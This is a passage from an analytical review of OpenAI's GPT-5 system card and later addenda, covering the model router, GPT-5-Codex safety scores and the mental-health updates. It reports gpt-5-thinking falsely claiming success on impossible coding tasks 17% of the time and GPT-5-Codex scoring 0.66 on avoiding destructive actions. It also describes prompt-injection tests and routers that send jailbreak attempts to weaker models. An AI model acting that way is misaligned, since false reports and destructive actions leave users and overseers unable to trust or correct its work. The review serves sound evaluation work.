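OpenAI also doesn't explain what kind of program the router is, whether it chooses again for every message in a conversation, or whether cost and server load affect the choice. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose.

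OpenAI's outside red-teaming included work within ChatGPT, as well as work on an internal platform and on the API's safeguards. OpenAI says that it tested the system "end-to-end directly in the final product". But this work was meant to assess risks from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI published no results about the router's choices, though the testers may have used it.

### The launch-day fault and the changes that followed

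GPT-5 began to reach ChatGPT users on 7 August 2025. The next day, Altman explained in a post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", "broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day". As a result, he wrote, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber".

Altman didn't say how long the fault lasted, how many people it affected or which model answered in the meantime. The drop in quality suggests that the fast model answered messages that should have gone to the reasoning model. Not everyone had GPT-5 yet. At one point on launch day, Altman reported that it had reached 20% of paying users.

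In the same post, Altman announced "some interventions to how the decision boundary works", meaning changes to how the router chooses a model for each message. He also promised to show users more clearly which model was answering, make it easier to turn on reasoning manually, and double the GPT-5 limits for Plus users. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), he responded to complaints that day in a Reddit Q&A. OpenAI has not added the fault to the card.

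Users complained about more than the fault. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and disliked how little control they had. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of a company that sells AI software, told her, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." The Decoder reported that some users found the switching opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models.

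Not all of the backlash was about the router. Many people were upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, and William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that the main problem was that GPT-5 did not feel like a big advance. The backlash is therefore weak evidence of how often the router chose badly.

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers could then contradict each other. He could not confirm this, and it doesn't match OpenAI's description, in which the router picks one model. Contradictions could arise more simply if the router chooses again for each message, since different models may then answer consecutive messages in the same conversation.

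How OpenAI moved old conversations to GPT-5 may have added to the confusion. According to BGR, chats with o3 continued with GPT-5 Thinking, but chats with o4-mini continued with the routed GPT-5, even though the card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as o4-mini's successor. Someone who had picked o4-mini because it was a reasoning model could now get answers from a non-reasoning model.

On 12 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced the menu of Auto, Fast and Thinking. OpenAI expected most users to want Auto. The new weekly limit of 3,000 messages for GPT-5 Thinking was fifteen times the Plus plan's limit at launch. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for all paying users. The Decoder reported that, around the same time, ChatGPT began to show which model had written an answer when a user hovered over the Regenerate button. Users still could not see why the router had chosen that model.

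### How many people reached a reasoning model

The only usage figures from this period come from a statement by Altman that Willison (2025) posted on 10 August. Altman wrote that "the percentage of users using reasoning models each day" had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users.

Altman's figures are shares of users, not messages, so someone who sent one message to a reasoning model counts the same as someone who sent fifty. If all free users sent the same number of messages, and the 7% who used a reasoning model did so for a tenth of theirs, only 0.7% of free users' messages went to a reasoning model. If those users did so for all their messages, the share was 7%. Both cases fit Altman's figures, so the figures don't measure how often the router chose gpt-5-thinking.

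Altman also didn't separate automatic switches from manual ones, which matters most for Plus users, who could select GPT-5 Thinking themselves. The figures are also very early. OpenAI had warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, and the router had been broken for part of launch day.

On a typical day, about 93% of free users and 76% of Plus users got no answers from a reasoning model. The card's most impressive results are for gpt-5-thinking, but these users were using gpt-5-main and, once they reached their limits, gpt-5-main-mini, so the results for those two models were the relevant ones for them.

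The increase is also some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI built the router to keep people away from expensive models, since many more people reached a reasoning model than before. But the suspicion could still be right about some users. People who had rarely used reasoning models got more access, while heavy users on the Plus plan initially faced a lower limit, as The Decoder noted.

### How routing changes the failure rate

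If OpenAI had published the router's choices, readers could have combined them with the models' results. For a system with two models, the formula is:

failure rate = average over all messages x of [(1 − r(x)) × f_main(x) + r(x) × f_thinking(x)]

Here r(x) is the chance that the router sends message x to gpt-5-thinking, and f_main(x) and f_thinking(x) are the chances that gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking fail on that message. A failure can be anything a test measures, such as a factual error or an unsafe answer. To account for usage limits, the formula would need more terms for the mini models.

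An invented example shows why it matters which messages the router picks for gpt-5-thinking. Suppose 80% of messages are easy and 20% are hard. gpt-5-main fails on 1% of the easy messages and 20% of the hard ones, while gpt-5-thinking fails on 1% and 5%. The router sends 20% of all messages to gpt-5-thinking.

| Messages that go to gpt-5-thinking | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the hard ones | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% | 1.8% |
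| A random fifth | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%) | 4.2% |
| Only easy ones | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% | 4.8% |

All three rows use the same models and would require OpenAI to pay for the same amount of reasoning, but the failure rate in the last row is more than two and a half times that in the first. The first row does as well as using gpt-5-thinking for everything, and the last does no better than using gpt-5-main for everything.

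With these numbers, the result depends only on h, the share of hard messages that the router sends to gpt-5-thinking:

failure rate = 4.8% − 3% × h

A router that recognised 60% of the hard messages would have a failure rate of 3.0%. Sending more easy messages to gpt-5-thinking would increase cost and response time without preventing any failures. If a perfect router broke down and sent everything to gpt-5-main, as may have happened on launch day, the failure rate would rise from 1.8% to 4.8%, although neither model had changed.

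OpenAI would therefore need to publish more than the share of messages that each model answers. Across all messages in the example, gpt-5-main fails 4.8% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 1.8%. Weighting these rates by traffic gives 0.8 × 4.8% + 0.2 × 1.8% = 4.2%, which is correct only if the router chooses at random.

Routing can also make live results misleading. With a perfect router, gpt-5-main would get only easy messages and might fail on 1% of them, while gpt-5-thinking would get only hard ones and might fail on 5%. In live traffic, gpt-5-thinking would then look worse even though it is the better model. OpenAI avoided this problem in its main test of factual errors by using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations in general. The results are therefore suitable for comparing the models, but they don't show how often each one fails on the messages the router sends it.

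The problem could also affect the card's online comparison of sycophancy in gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not say whether the router was active. If it was, gpt-5-main may have received a different mix of conversations than GPT-4o did, which could explain some of the reduction in sycophancy.

### Research on testing routers

Other researchers have tested routers on systems they controlled. *HRBench* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a model should reason. To create training examples for a router, it runs each problem in every available mode and records which mode gives correct answers with the fewest tokens. The same procedure could test a router by running each message through both models, identifying the cheapest one that answers adequately, and counting how often the router picks it. OpenAI had everything it needed to run this test on GPT-5.

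One of the routers in *HRBench* also has a language model make a short preliminary judgement in a fixed format. As a useful safeguard, the system defaults to full reasoning if that output is malformed, so this kind of error slows the response rather than lowering its quality. The launch-day fault suggests that GPT-5 had no equivalent default, or that its default did not work.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes several public benchmarks for routers. In one of them, RouterEval, routers choose from sets of three to a thousand models. Its results show that a capable router can do better than the best single model available to it, because different models fail on different questions. Likewise, a router that consistently picked the wrong model would do worse than any of them. The results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking therefore don't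 set firm upper or lower limits on how well the routed system performs.

The survey's most relevant safety finding, from the DSC benchmark by Kassem and colleagues, is that routers trained on people's preferences can choose a model based on the category of a request, and so send jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models. OpenAI's router was trained partly on preferences, so it could have the same weakness, although nobody has published evidence that it does.

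Based on the card's jailbreak results on non-violent crime, 6.6% of answers would be unsafe, before any other protections, if the router sent all such prompts to gpt-5-main. The rate would be 0.5% if it sent them all to gpt-5-thinking, and about 3.6% if it sent a random half to each model.

*RADE* (2026) proposes that a router that takes safety into account should consider how serious a failure would be as well as how good the answer is likely to be. It should also still be able to switch to a stronger model after an answer has been generated. A message may look simple until a search fails or the evidence conflicts. OpenAI mentions neither feature in its description of GPT-5's router, which "quickly decides" between the models.

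Testing single messages would not be enough either. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), existing routers ignore the earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI's router may be an exception, since the type of conversation is one of its inputs. But a router that judged each message separately might never send the safer model a harmful conversation that built up gradually from harmless-looking messages. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks consist of long conversations and would have been well suited to checking this.

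Even a good test result might not last. *False Floors* (2026) argues that evaluations of safety routing become unreliable under distribution shift, when the messages people send differ from those in the test.

### Reporting by model or by product

It makes sense to report results by model because developers call gpt-5 directly, without a router, so a score for the routed system would describe something they can't use. Nor would it describe what ChatGPT users get when they select Fast or Thinking. Separate results also show what a determined attacker could reach, since a paying user can bypass the router by choosing Fast, the easier model to jailbreak.

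The router also changes too often for a single score to stay accurate. OpenAI trains it continuously, altered its decision boundary the day after publishing the card, and by October was using it to redirect conversations that showed signs of acute distress. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that an advantage of systems like GPT-5 is that developers can upgrade one part at a time. Each upgrade would make the whole system's score outdated, but results for the unchanged parts would still hold.

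This argument has limits, because the models changed too. On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer. It reported no increase in sycophancy on the tests it had used for the card, but gave no new scores in the announcement. OpenAI published results for a model that it changed eight days later, so it can do the same for a router.

Reporting only by model leaves the default version of the product untested. Most people did not choose between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, and they can't learn from the card how often they would get the better answer. Testing each model alone also could not have revealed the launch-day fault, because both were presumably working normally. Meta intended its system cards to fill this gap.

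OpenAI was right to base the card on results by model, because they are useful to more people and stay valid longer. But it could also have included a dated score for Auto on the Production Benchmarks, along with the share of the benchmark conversations that each model answered.

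## The GPT-5-Codex addendum of September 2025

On 15 September 2025, less than six weeks after the GPT-5 card, OpenAI published a seven-page addendum to it. The addendum covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself, editing files and running commands. All the new results are for this one model, so they are easier to attribute than those in the main card. It is harder to separate what OpenAI measured on GPT-5-Codex from what it carried over from GPT-5.

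### What GPT-5-Codex is and where it ran

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks in various environments. It wanted the model to write code in a human style, follow instructions precisely, and keep running tests until they passed. OpenAI had trained the model's o3-based predecessor, codex-1, in the same way.

Developers could use GPT-5-Codex on their own computers, through a command-line program or a code editor extension, or in OpenAI's cloud, through the Codex website, the code-hosting service GitHub or the ChatGPT mobile app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the model was the default for cloud tasks and code review, and optional for local work.

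OpenAI doesn't specify which of the August models it used as the starting point for GPT-5-Codex. Willison (2025), in *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, first called the model a fine-tuned GPT-5, then corrected himself because OpenAI calls it only a "version of GPT-5". OpenAI almost certainly started from gpt-5-thinking, since GPT-5-Codex is a reasoning model and OpenAI compares it with gpt-5-thinking throughout.

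GPT-5-Codex varies its reasoning time much more than GPT-5 does. OpenAI sorted its employees' requests by how much text the model generated. In the lowest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5, and in the highest tenth it worked for about twice as long. In testing, it sometimes worked alone for more than seven hours.

According to the release post, OpenAI tested GPT-5-Codex on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems instead of the 477 it used for GPT-5, so the new score is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 74.9%. When OpenAI added GPT-5-Codex to the API on 23 September, it also said in the post that it would regularly update the underlying snapshot. The addendum and the published scores therefore describe the model as it was at launch.

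### Chat safety tests for a coding model

OpenAI recommended GPT-5-Codex only for agentic coding and did not intend it for general chat. It still ran chat safety tests, as it had for codex-1. Developers discuss their code with the model and can also ask it about other things.

The tests also show whether the extra training damaged the model's original safety behaviour, but they reveal much less about the risks of a coding agent. Two months later, OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it did not consider such tests reflective of real-world risk for a coding model.

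This time OpenAI used the harder Production Benchmarks instead of the Standard set. The table starts with the category in which GPT-5-Codex gained most on gpt-5-thinking and ends with those in which it fell furthest behind:

| Category (not_unsafe, higher is better) | GPT-5-Codex | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.717 |
| Personal data | 0.922 | 0.877 | 0.830 |
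| Non-violent hate | 0.926 | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| Threatening hate | 0.859 | 0.822 | 0.677 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.958 | 0.931 | 0.939 |
| Violent crime | 0.935 | 0.912 | 0.829 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.824 |
| Extremism | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.920 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.945 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.719 | 0.755 | 0.666 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.919 | 0.955 | 0.864 |

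GPT-5-Codex scored higher than gpt-5-thinking in seven categories and lower in four. The coding training does not seem to have uniformly weakened the model's safety behaviour.

All three models scored close to the maximum on OpenAI's version of StrongReject. GPT-5-Codex scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking on three types of request and matched it on the fourth.

| Type of jailbroken request (not_unsafe) | GPT-5-Codex | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
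|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Violence | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

The figures for gpt-5-thinking and o3 are identical to those in the August card, so OpenAI probably reused them and tested only the new model.

### The claim that GPT-5-Codex beats o3 on every test

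Below the first of these tables, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5-Codex "overperforms OpenAI o3 on all baseline safety evals", but its own figures contradict this. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.945 and o3 scored 0.957. On jailbreaks about abuse, disinformation and hate, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.993 and o3 scored 0.995. The claim has one exception in eleven comparisons if it covers only the Production Benchmarks, or two in fifteen if it covers everything under the heading "Baseline Model Safety Evaluations".

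The gaps in both exceptions are too small to show that GPT-5-Codex is less safe than o3. If a test had 1,000 prompts, a difference of 0.002 would be two answers. OpenAI doesn't report the number of test items or a margin of error, so readers can't check how much of any gap is due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, recommends reporting both, and comparing two models' results on each question, not only their averages.

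Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a way to estimate what is missing. After comparing many pairs of models on the same questions, Wang found a rule of thumb that holds for many tests. If a model scores p on N questions, the standard error of the gap between it and another model is roughly:

standard error ≈ √(p × (1 − p) / N)

By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors wide. Rearranging gives the number of items the test would need:

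N ≈ 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / gap²

For sexual content involving minors, this is 3.84 × 0.945 × 0.055 / 0.012², or about 1,400 conversations. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps, with GPT-5-Codex's score as p.

| Comparison | Gap | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks on abuse, disinformation and hate: below o3 | 0.002 | About 6,700 |
| Sexual content involving minors: below o3 | 0.012 | About 1,400 |
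| Threatening harassment: below gpt-5-thinking | 0.036 | About 600 |
| Self-harm instructions: below gpt-5-thinking | 0.036 | About 220 |
| Non-violent crime: above o3 | 0.141 | About 25 |

These figures are rough because the rule comes mostly from coding and mathematics tests, but they are still useful for telling the results apart. The improvement over o3 on non-violent crime would be clear even in a small test, while the jailbreak gap would be meaningful only in a very large one.

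They also bear on OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5-Codex scored below gpt-5-thinking in four categories because of "natural noise". That is plausible for extremism, where the gap is 0.008, but less obviously so for self-harm instructions, where GPT-5-Codex gave unsafe answers 8.1% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 4.5%. A few hundred conversations could be enough to rule out chance for that gap of 0.036. In August, OpenAI had identified which of gpt-5-main's differences were statistically significant, so it could have done the same here. If gaps of 0.036 are noise, GPT-5-Codex's lead of 0.037 over gpt-5-thinking on threatening hate may be noise as well.

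More test items would not remove all the uncertainty, because the grader is also a language model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had a single grader judge them under twelve prompts that defined harm the same way but were worded differently. The share of one model's answers that the grader called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

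Most of this instability came from requests about copyright. In the other six categories, the average changed by at most 5.4 percentage points, which is still more than four times the gap between GPT-5-Codex and o3 on sexual content involving minors. Rewording the requests often changed the order of closely matched models but did not erase large differences between models.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reached a similar conclusion using several graders. In a safety test with 141 responses, the choice of grader was the largest source of uncertainty in the average score. In this and a second application, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If OpenAI used the same grader for all three models, some of this error should cancel out in its comparisons, but not all of it, because Zhang found that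 rewording the grader's prompt affected some models far more than others.

A score can depend heavily on the test setup. In the July card for ChatGPT agent, o3 scored 0.779 on the Production Benchmarks for sexual content involving minors, and in September it scored 0.957. That increase is about fifteen times the gap between o3 and GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI may have changed the conversations, the grader, the policy or o3 itself.

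OpenAI's claim is therefore wrong as written, though a weaker version would be well supported. GPT-5-Codex was clearly safer than o3 in conversations about crime, threatening hate and self-harm intent, and about as safe or somewhat safer elsewhere.

### Malware and prompt injection

Two tests deal with coding risks directly. Both compare GPT-5-Codex with codex-1, and the codex-1 figures match those from May.

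| Test | GPT-5-Codex | codex-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with malware | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ignoring prompt injections while coding | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The malware test is a "golden set" of cases that OpenAI's policy experts wrote. For training, OpenAI generated a wide range of synthetic prompts, code snippets and computer environments related to malware. It trained the model to refuse the most dangerous requests and to handle ambiguous ones without excessive caution, because legitimate work on an operating system's kernel can look much like malware development.

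A model can score 1.00 without always refusing. If the set had 100 cases, a model that failed 3% of the time would still pass all of them about once in 20 attempts. The test also doesn't measure whether the model refuses legitimate work, which OpenAI had set out to avoid. In May, OpenAI had also used a larger malware test that included ambiguous requests, but it reported no result for GPT-5-Codex on that test.

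The prompt-injection test includes attempts to make the model abandon its task and attempts to make it do something specific later, such as output the word "HACKED!". Codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex scored the same, but GPT-5-Codex could encounter far more text from strangers. It could search the web and make network calls when running locally, whereas codex-1, at its May launch, worked in a cloud container that had no internet access while the model was in control. If each injection independently had a 2% chance of working, 35 injections would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

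OpenAI also left out its May test of whether the model admits that it could not finish a task. The closest evidence for GPT-5-Codex is that gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses to impossible programming tasks 17% of the time. Further training on code could have raised or lowered that rate, and a false report of success matters more when the model has worked unwatched for several hours.

### New evidence and inherited evidence

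For severe risks, OpenAI relied largely on its work on GPT-5. The table separates what OpenAI measured on GPT-5-Codex from what it carried over from GPT-5.

| Subject | Basis in the addendum | Scores for GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content and jailbreaks | New tests | Published |
| Malware and prompt injection | New tests | Published |
| Cybersecurity capability | New tests | Not published |
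| High designation in biology and chemistry | Carried over from gpt-5-thinking | None |
| Biological safeguards | Carried over from GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent | None |
| AI self-improvement | Not discussed | None |

Carrying over the High designation is reasonable. OpenAI already applies the safeguards that a High model needs, so if training on coding made the model slightly better at biology, the same safeguards would apply unless it reached Critical. The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker. OpenAI says it enabled them for GPT-5-Codex, but it doesn't report how well the monitors work on coding sessions. Even the accuracy figures it gave in August came from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

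Inheriting an earlier model's classification is riskier when that model fell below a threshold, because more training could push the new one over it. OpenAI did run new cybersecurity tests, and it reports "significant improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and the cyber range. It gives no scores, so readers have to rely on the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the model is below High.

OpenAI published some of the missing detail in the November card, which lists four of the cyber range's five original scenarios, each marked as passed or failed based on 16 attempts. GPT-5 failed all four. GPT-5-Codex passed two, gaining higher access rights in a small network and setting up remote control of an isolated machine. It failed to obtain cloud credentials from a web server or to break into the online retailer. OpenAI had classed both of the scenarios it passed as light, so these results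 support the finding that the model was below High. They also show a real change from GPT-5 that the September addendum left out.

The September addendum's omission of AI self-improvement is harder to justify. OpenAI had covered this area in the codex-1 addendum, and several of its self-improvement tests consist of software engineering, which it had just trained GPT-5-Codex to do. Willison noted that the score on OpenAI's internal test of restructuring existing code rose from 33.9% for GPT-5 to 51.3% for GPT-5-Codex. Restructuring code is a long way from automating AI research, but the improvement is a reason to rerun the tests.

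### The sandbox and network access

The remaining safeguards are part of the Codex product. Codex runs the model's commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. In the cloud, the sandbox is an isolated container on OpenAI's servers. On a Mac or Linux computer, Codex confines the model using the operating system's security features. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and prevents the model from editing files outside the current project. *Agent approvals & security*, a later page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes the same defaults.

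Blocking the network limits the damage from a successful prompt injection, because the model can't send stolen code anywhere. It also prevents some ordinary work, such as installing a missing software package. OpenAI therefore lets cloud users turn on network access for each project, either to a list of approved sites or to the whole internet. Local users can approve individual commands to run outside the sandbox or give the model full access to their files and the network.

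The sandbox offers less protection against mistakes inside the project. In May, OpenAI had warned that a Codex running on a user's own computer could accidentally destroy data in any folder it could edit. GPT-5-Codex ran on users' computers, but the addendum included no test of this risk. When OpenAI introduced one in November, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 on avoiding destructive actions, such as reverting changes the user had made while the model was working.

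## The October and November 2025 addenda: sensitive conversations and GPT-5.1

OpenAI published two more addenda to the GPT-5 card, both about the chat models in ChatGPT. The first, dated 27 October 2025, compares two versions of the fast model that answers most messages. The second, dated 12 November 2025, covers the next generation, GPT-5.1, and includes the same two versions for comparison. Some of the scores for those earlier versions differ considerably between the two addenda.

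### The versions of 15 August and 3 October

The fast model that OpenAI tested for the August card, gpt-5-main, was ChatGPT's default for only eight days. On 15 August, OpenAI gave the default model a warmer personality because users had found the original too reserved and professional. According to OpenAI's release notes, the change was meant to be subtle, with the model adding small acknowledgements, such as "Good question", or briefly recognising the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy.

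OpenAI did not publish safety scores for the August 15 version until the October addendum, ten weeks later. On jailbreaks, that version scored 0.6 to 1.3 points below gpt-5-main in all four categories. These differences are small, but they show that a change presented as one of tone may also affect other results.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated the model again to help it recognise and support people in mental or emotional distress. Later that month, it made the fast model, now called GPT-5 Instant, the default for people who use ChatGPT without signing in.

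The October addendum compares only the August 15 and October 3 versions. It gives no scores for gpt-5-main or GPT-4o, so readers can see what the October update changed but not how much the default model had improved since before GPT-5.

### Gains in mental health and emotional reliance

The October addendum introduces two tests. The mental health test covers conversations in which a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and the default model's not_unsafe score on it rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The emotional reliance test covers unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, and the model's score on it rose from 0.507 to 0.976.

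OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post published with the addendum, describes how the company made the change. Its staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, checked them with outside clinicians, and used them to train and grade the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's.

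One of the post's examples is a long conversation with a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model acknowledges that the user is frightened but says clearly that no aircraft can do this. It then suggests calming exercises and encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post about the update, calls the new answers basically fine but regrets that OpenAI did not show the old ones beside them.

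The starting scores are low partly because OpenAI built the tests from conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This kind of selection can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models independently fail on a random 10% of conversations. On a test built entirely from the first model's failures, the first model would score 0 and the second about 0.90. OpenAI does not say which models' failures it used, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from selection.

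Besides these tests, OpenAI estimated how often the model gave undesirable responses in live traffic and asked clinicians to rate more than 1,800 responses. The table shows all the results as reductions in undesirable responses. The reductions for the automated tests are calculated from the scores before and after the update.

| Subject | Automated test, compared with the August 15 version | Live traffic, compared with the August 15 version | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
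|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | About 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The three figures are fairly close for suicide and self-harm, where OpenAI already had established tests, but for the two new subjects the automated tests show a much larger improvement than the clinicians' assessments do. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* suggests that the model overfitted, learning to do well on the tests without improving as much in general.

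Another possible explanation is that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August 15 version. heise's *ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's reason for changing the baseline is unclear. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August 15 version, the improvement over GPT-4o would be smaller. OpenAI published no automated scores for GPT-4o that could be used to check this.

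Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-5 was initially no better than GPT-4o on related subjects. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported that campaigners gave both models the same 120 prompts, including questions about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. With so few prompts, the gap could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that GPT-5 was safer from the start.

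The figures from live traffic are the best evidence that the October update helped, because they can't be a result of selecting difficult test conversations. They are still estimates, and for suicide and self-harm they include the effect of other safeguards introduced around the same time. The clinicians' ratings are also uncertain, because experts agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

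### Other results, including a decline in factual accuracy

OpenAI's release notes describe the October update only as an improvement for people in distress, but the model's scores rose on most of the other safety tests too. Ten of the eleven older categories in the Production Benchmarks improved, while extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Resistance to jailbreaks improved in all four categories, and results on requests with images barely changed.

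In August, OpenAI promised to improve gpt-5-main in the two categories where it was significantly worse than GPT-4o. In the October results, the score for exploitative sexual content rose from 0.785 to 0.910, but the score for threatening hate rose only from 0.780 to 0.791.

The default model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and its hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The August card also gives 0.44 and 0.52 for GPT-4o, so the default model had lost the small lead over its predecessor that OpenAI reported at launch.

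The rise in wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance. The hallucination rate rose by 3 points, and on a test of about 4,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points by Wang's rule of thumb, used earlier for GPT-5-Codex. The evidence that accuracy fell is weaker, because OpenAI rounds the scores to two decimal places and the true gap could be as small as 1 point.

The addendum does not discuss the decline. It refers readers to the August card for more about hallucinations, but the results there are for the launch models. Training the model to respond differently to distress may have changed how it answers factual questions, or OpenAI may have made other changes in the same update. The decline probably affected users less than the scores suggest, because SimpleQA tests models without web search and ChatGPT can look facts up.

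### Where ChatGPT sent people in distress

While OpenAI worked on the October update, it used the router as a temporary remedy. In late August, after what the company called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) set out its plans. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking when the system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

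By the end of September, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router worked message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out is broader than acute distress. He also said the router might send these messages to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations. Users had identified one called gpt-5-chat-safety, but neither addendum lists results for it.

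On 3 October, OpenAI changed the router to send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model that does not reason. OpenAI wrote in the release notes that Instant "now performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" in these conversations and would answer faster.

OpenAI gave no scores for GPT-5 Thinking to support either decision at the time. They appeared in November, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025):

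| Test (not_unsafe) | August 15 default | gpt-5-thinking | October 3 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.893 | 0.959 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.943 |

In September, sending these conversations to gpt-5-thinking was better than leaving them with the default model, which scored lower on all four tests. But it worked poorly for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult examples, gpt-5-thinking still gave disallowed responses 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the August 15 default. Following safety rules more consistently could not help much if the model had not yet learned how to respond to delusions.

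The scores only partly support the decision to switch to Instant in October. By then, Instant was much better than gpt-5-thinking on mental health and emotional reliance, so "just as well" was an understatement. But it was worse on self-harm. In conversations about self-harm intent, the October default gave unsafe responses 10.7% of the time, compared with 4.1% for gpt-5-thinking. By the same rule of thumb, about 85 conversations would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation for that gap.

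The October rule also seems to have left some users with the model that handled delusions less well. OpenAI describes the rule as covering users who had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, and does not mention those who had selected GPT-5 Thinking. If the router did not redirect their conversations, they continued to get a model that scored 0.466 on the mental health test, about half of Instant's score.

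Many subscribers objected to being switched to another model at all. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users could not turn the system off, and quoted one who called the model picker "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that in a November Reddit Q&A about GPT-5.1, users told OpenAI that the router reacted to complaints about work or to violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. It cautioned that such users are more engaged and technically knowledgeable than most ChatGPT users.

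False alarms are hard to avoid when a detector is looking for something rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million messages, so about eleven of every twelve switches would be unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares its measurements to screening for a rare disease, but it has not published the router's error rates.

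The estimate of how many people are affected is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that this is at least ten times lower than the rate in the general population. Either the detection misses many cases or most people with these conditions do not reveal them in their messages.

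Some of the Reddit users also reported choosing GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and receiving answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". This does not match the October description, in which sensitive conversations go to Instant. OpenAI may have changed the rule again. If the label was accurate, ChatGPT was sending sensitive messages to a model that the November addendum does not cover.

### GPT-5.1 Instant, Thinking and Auto

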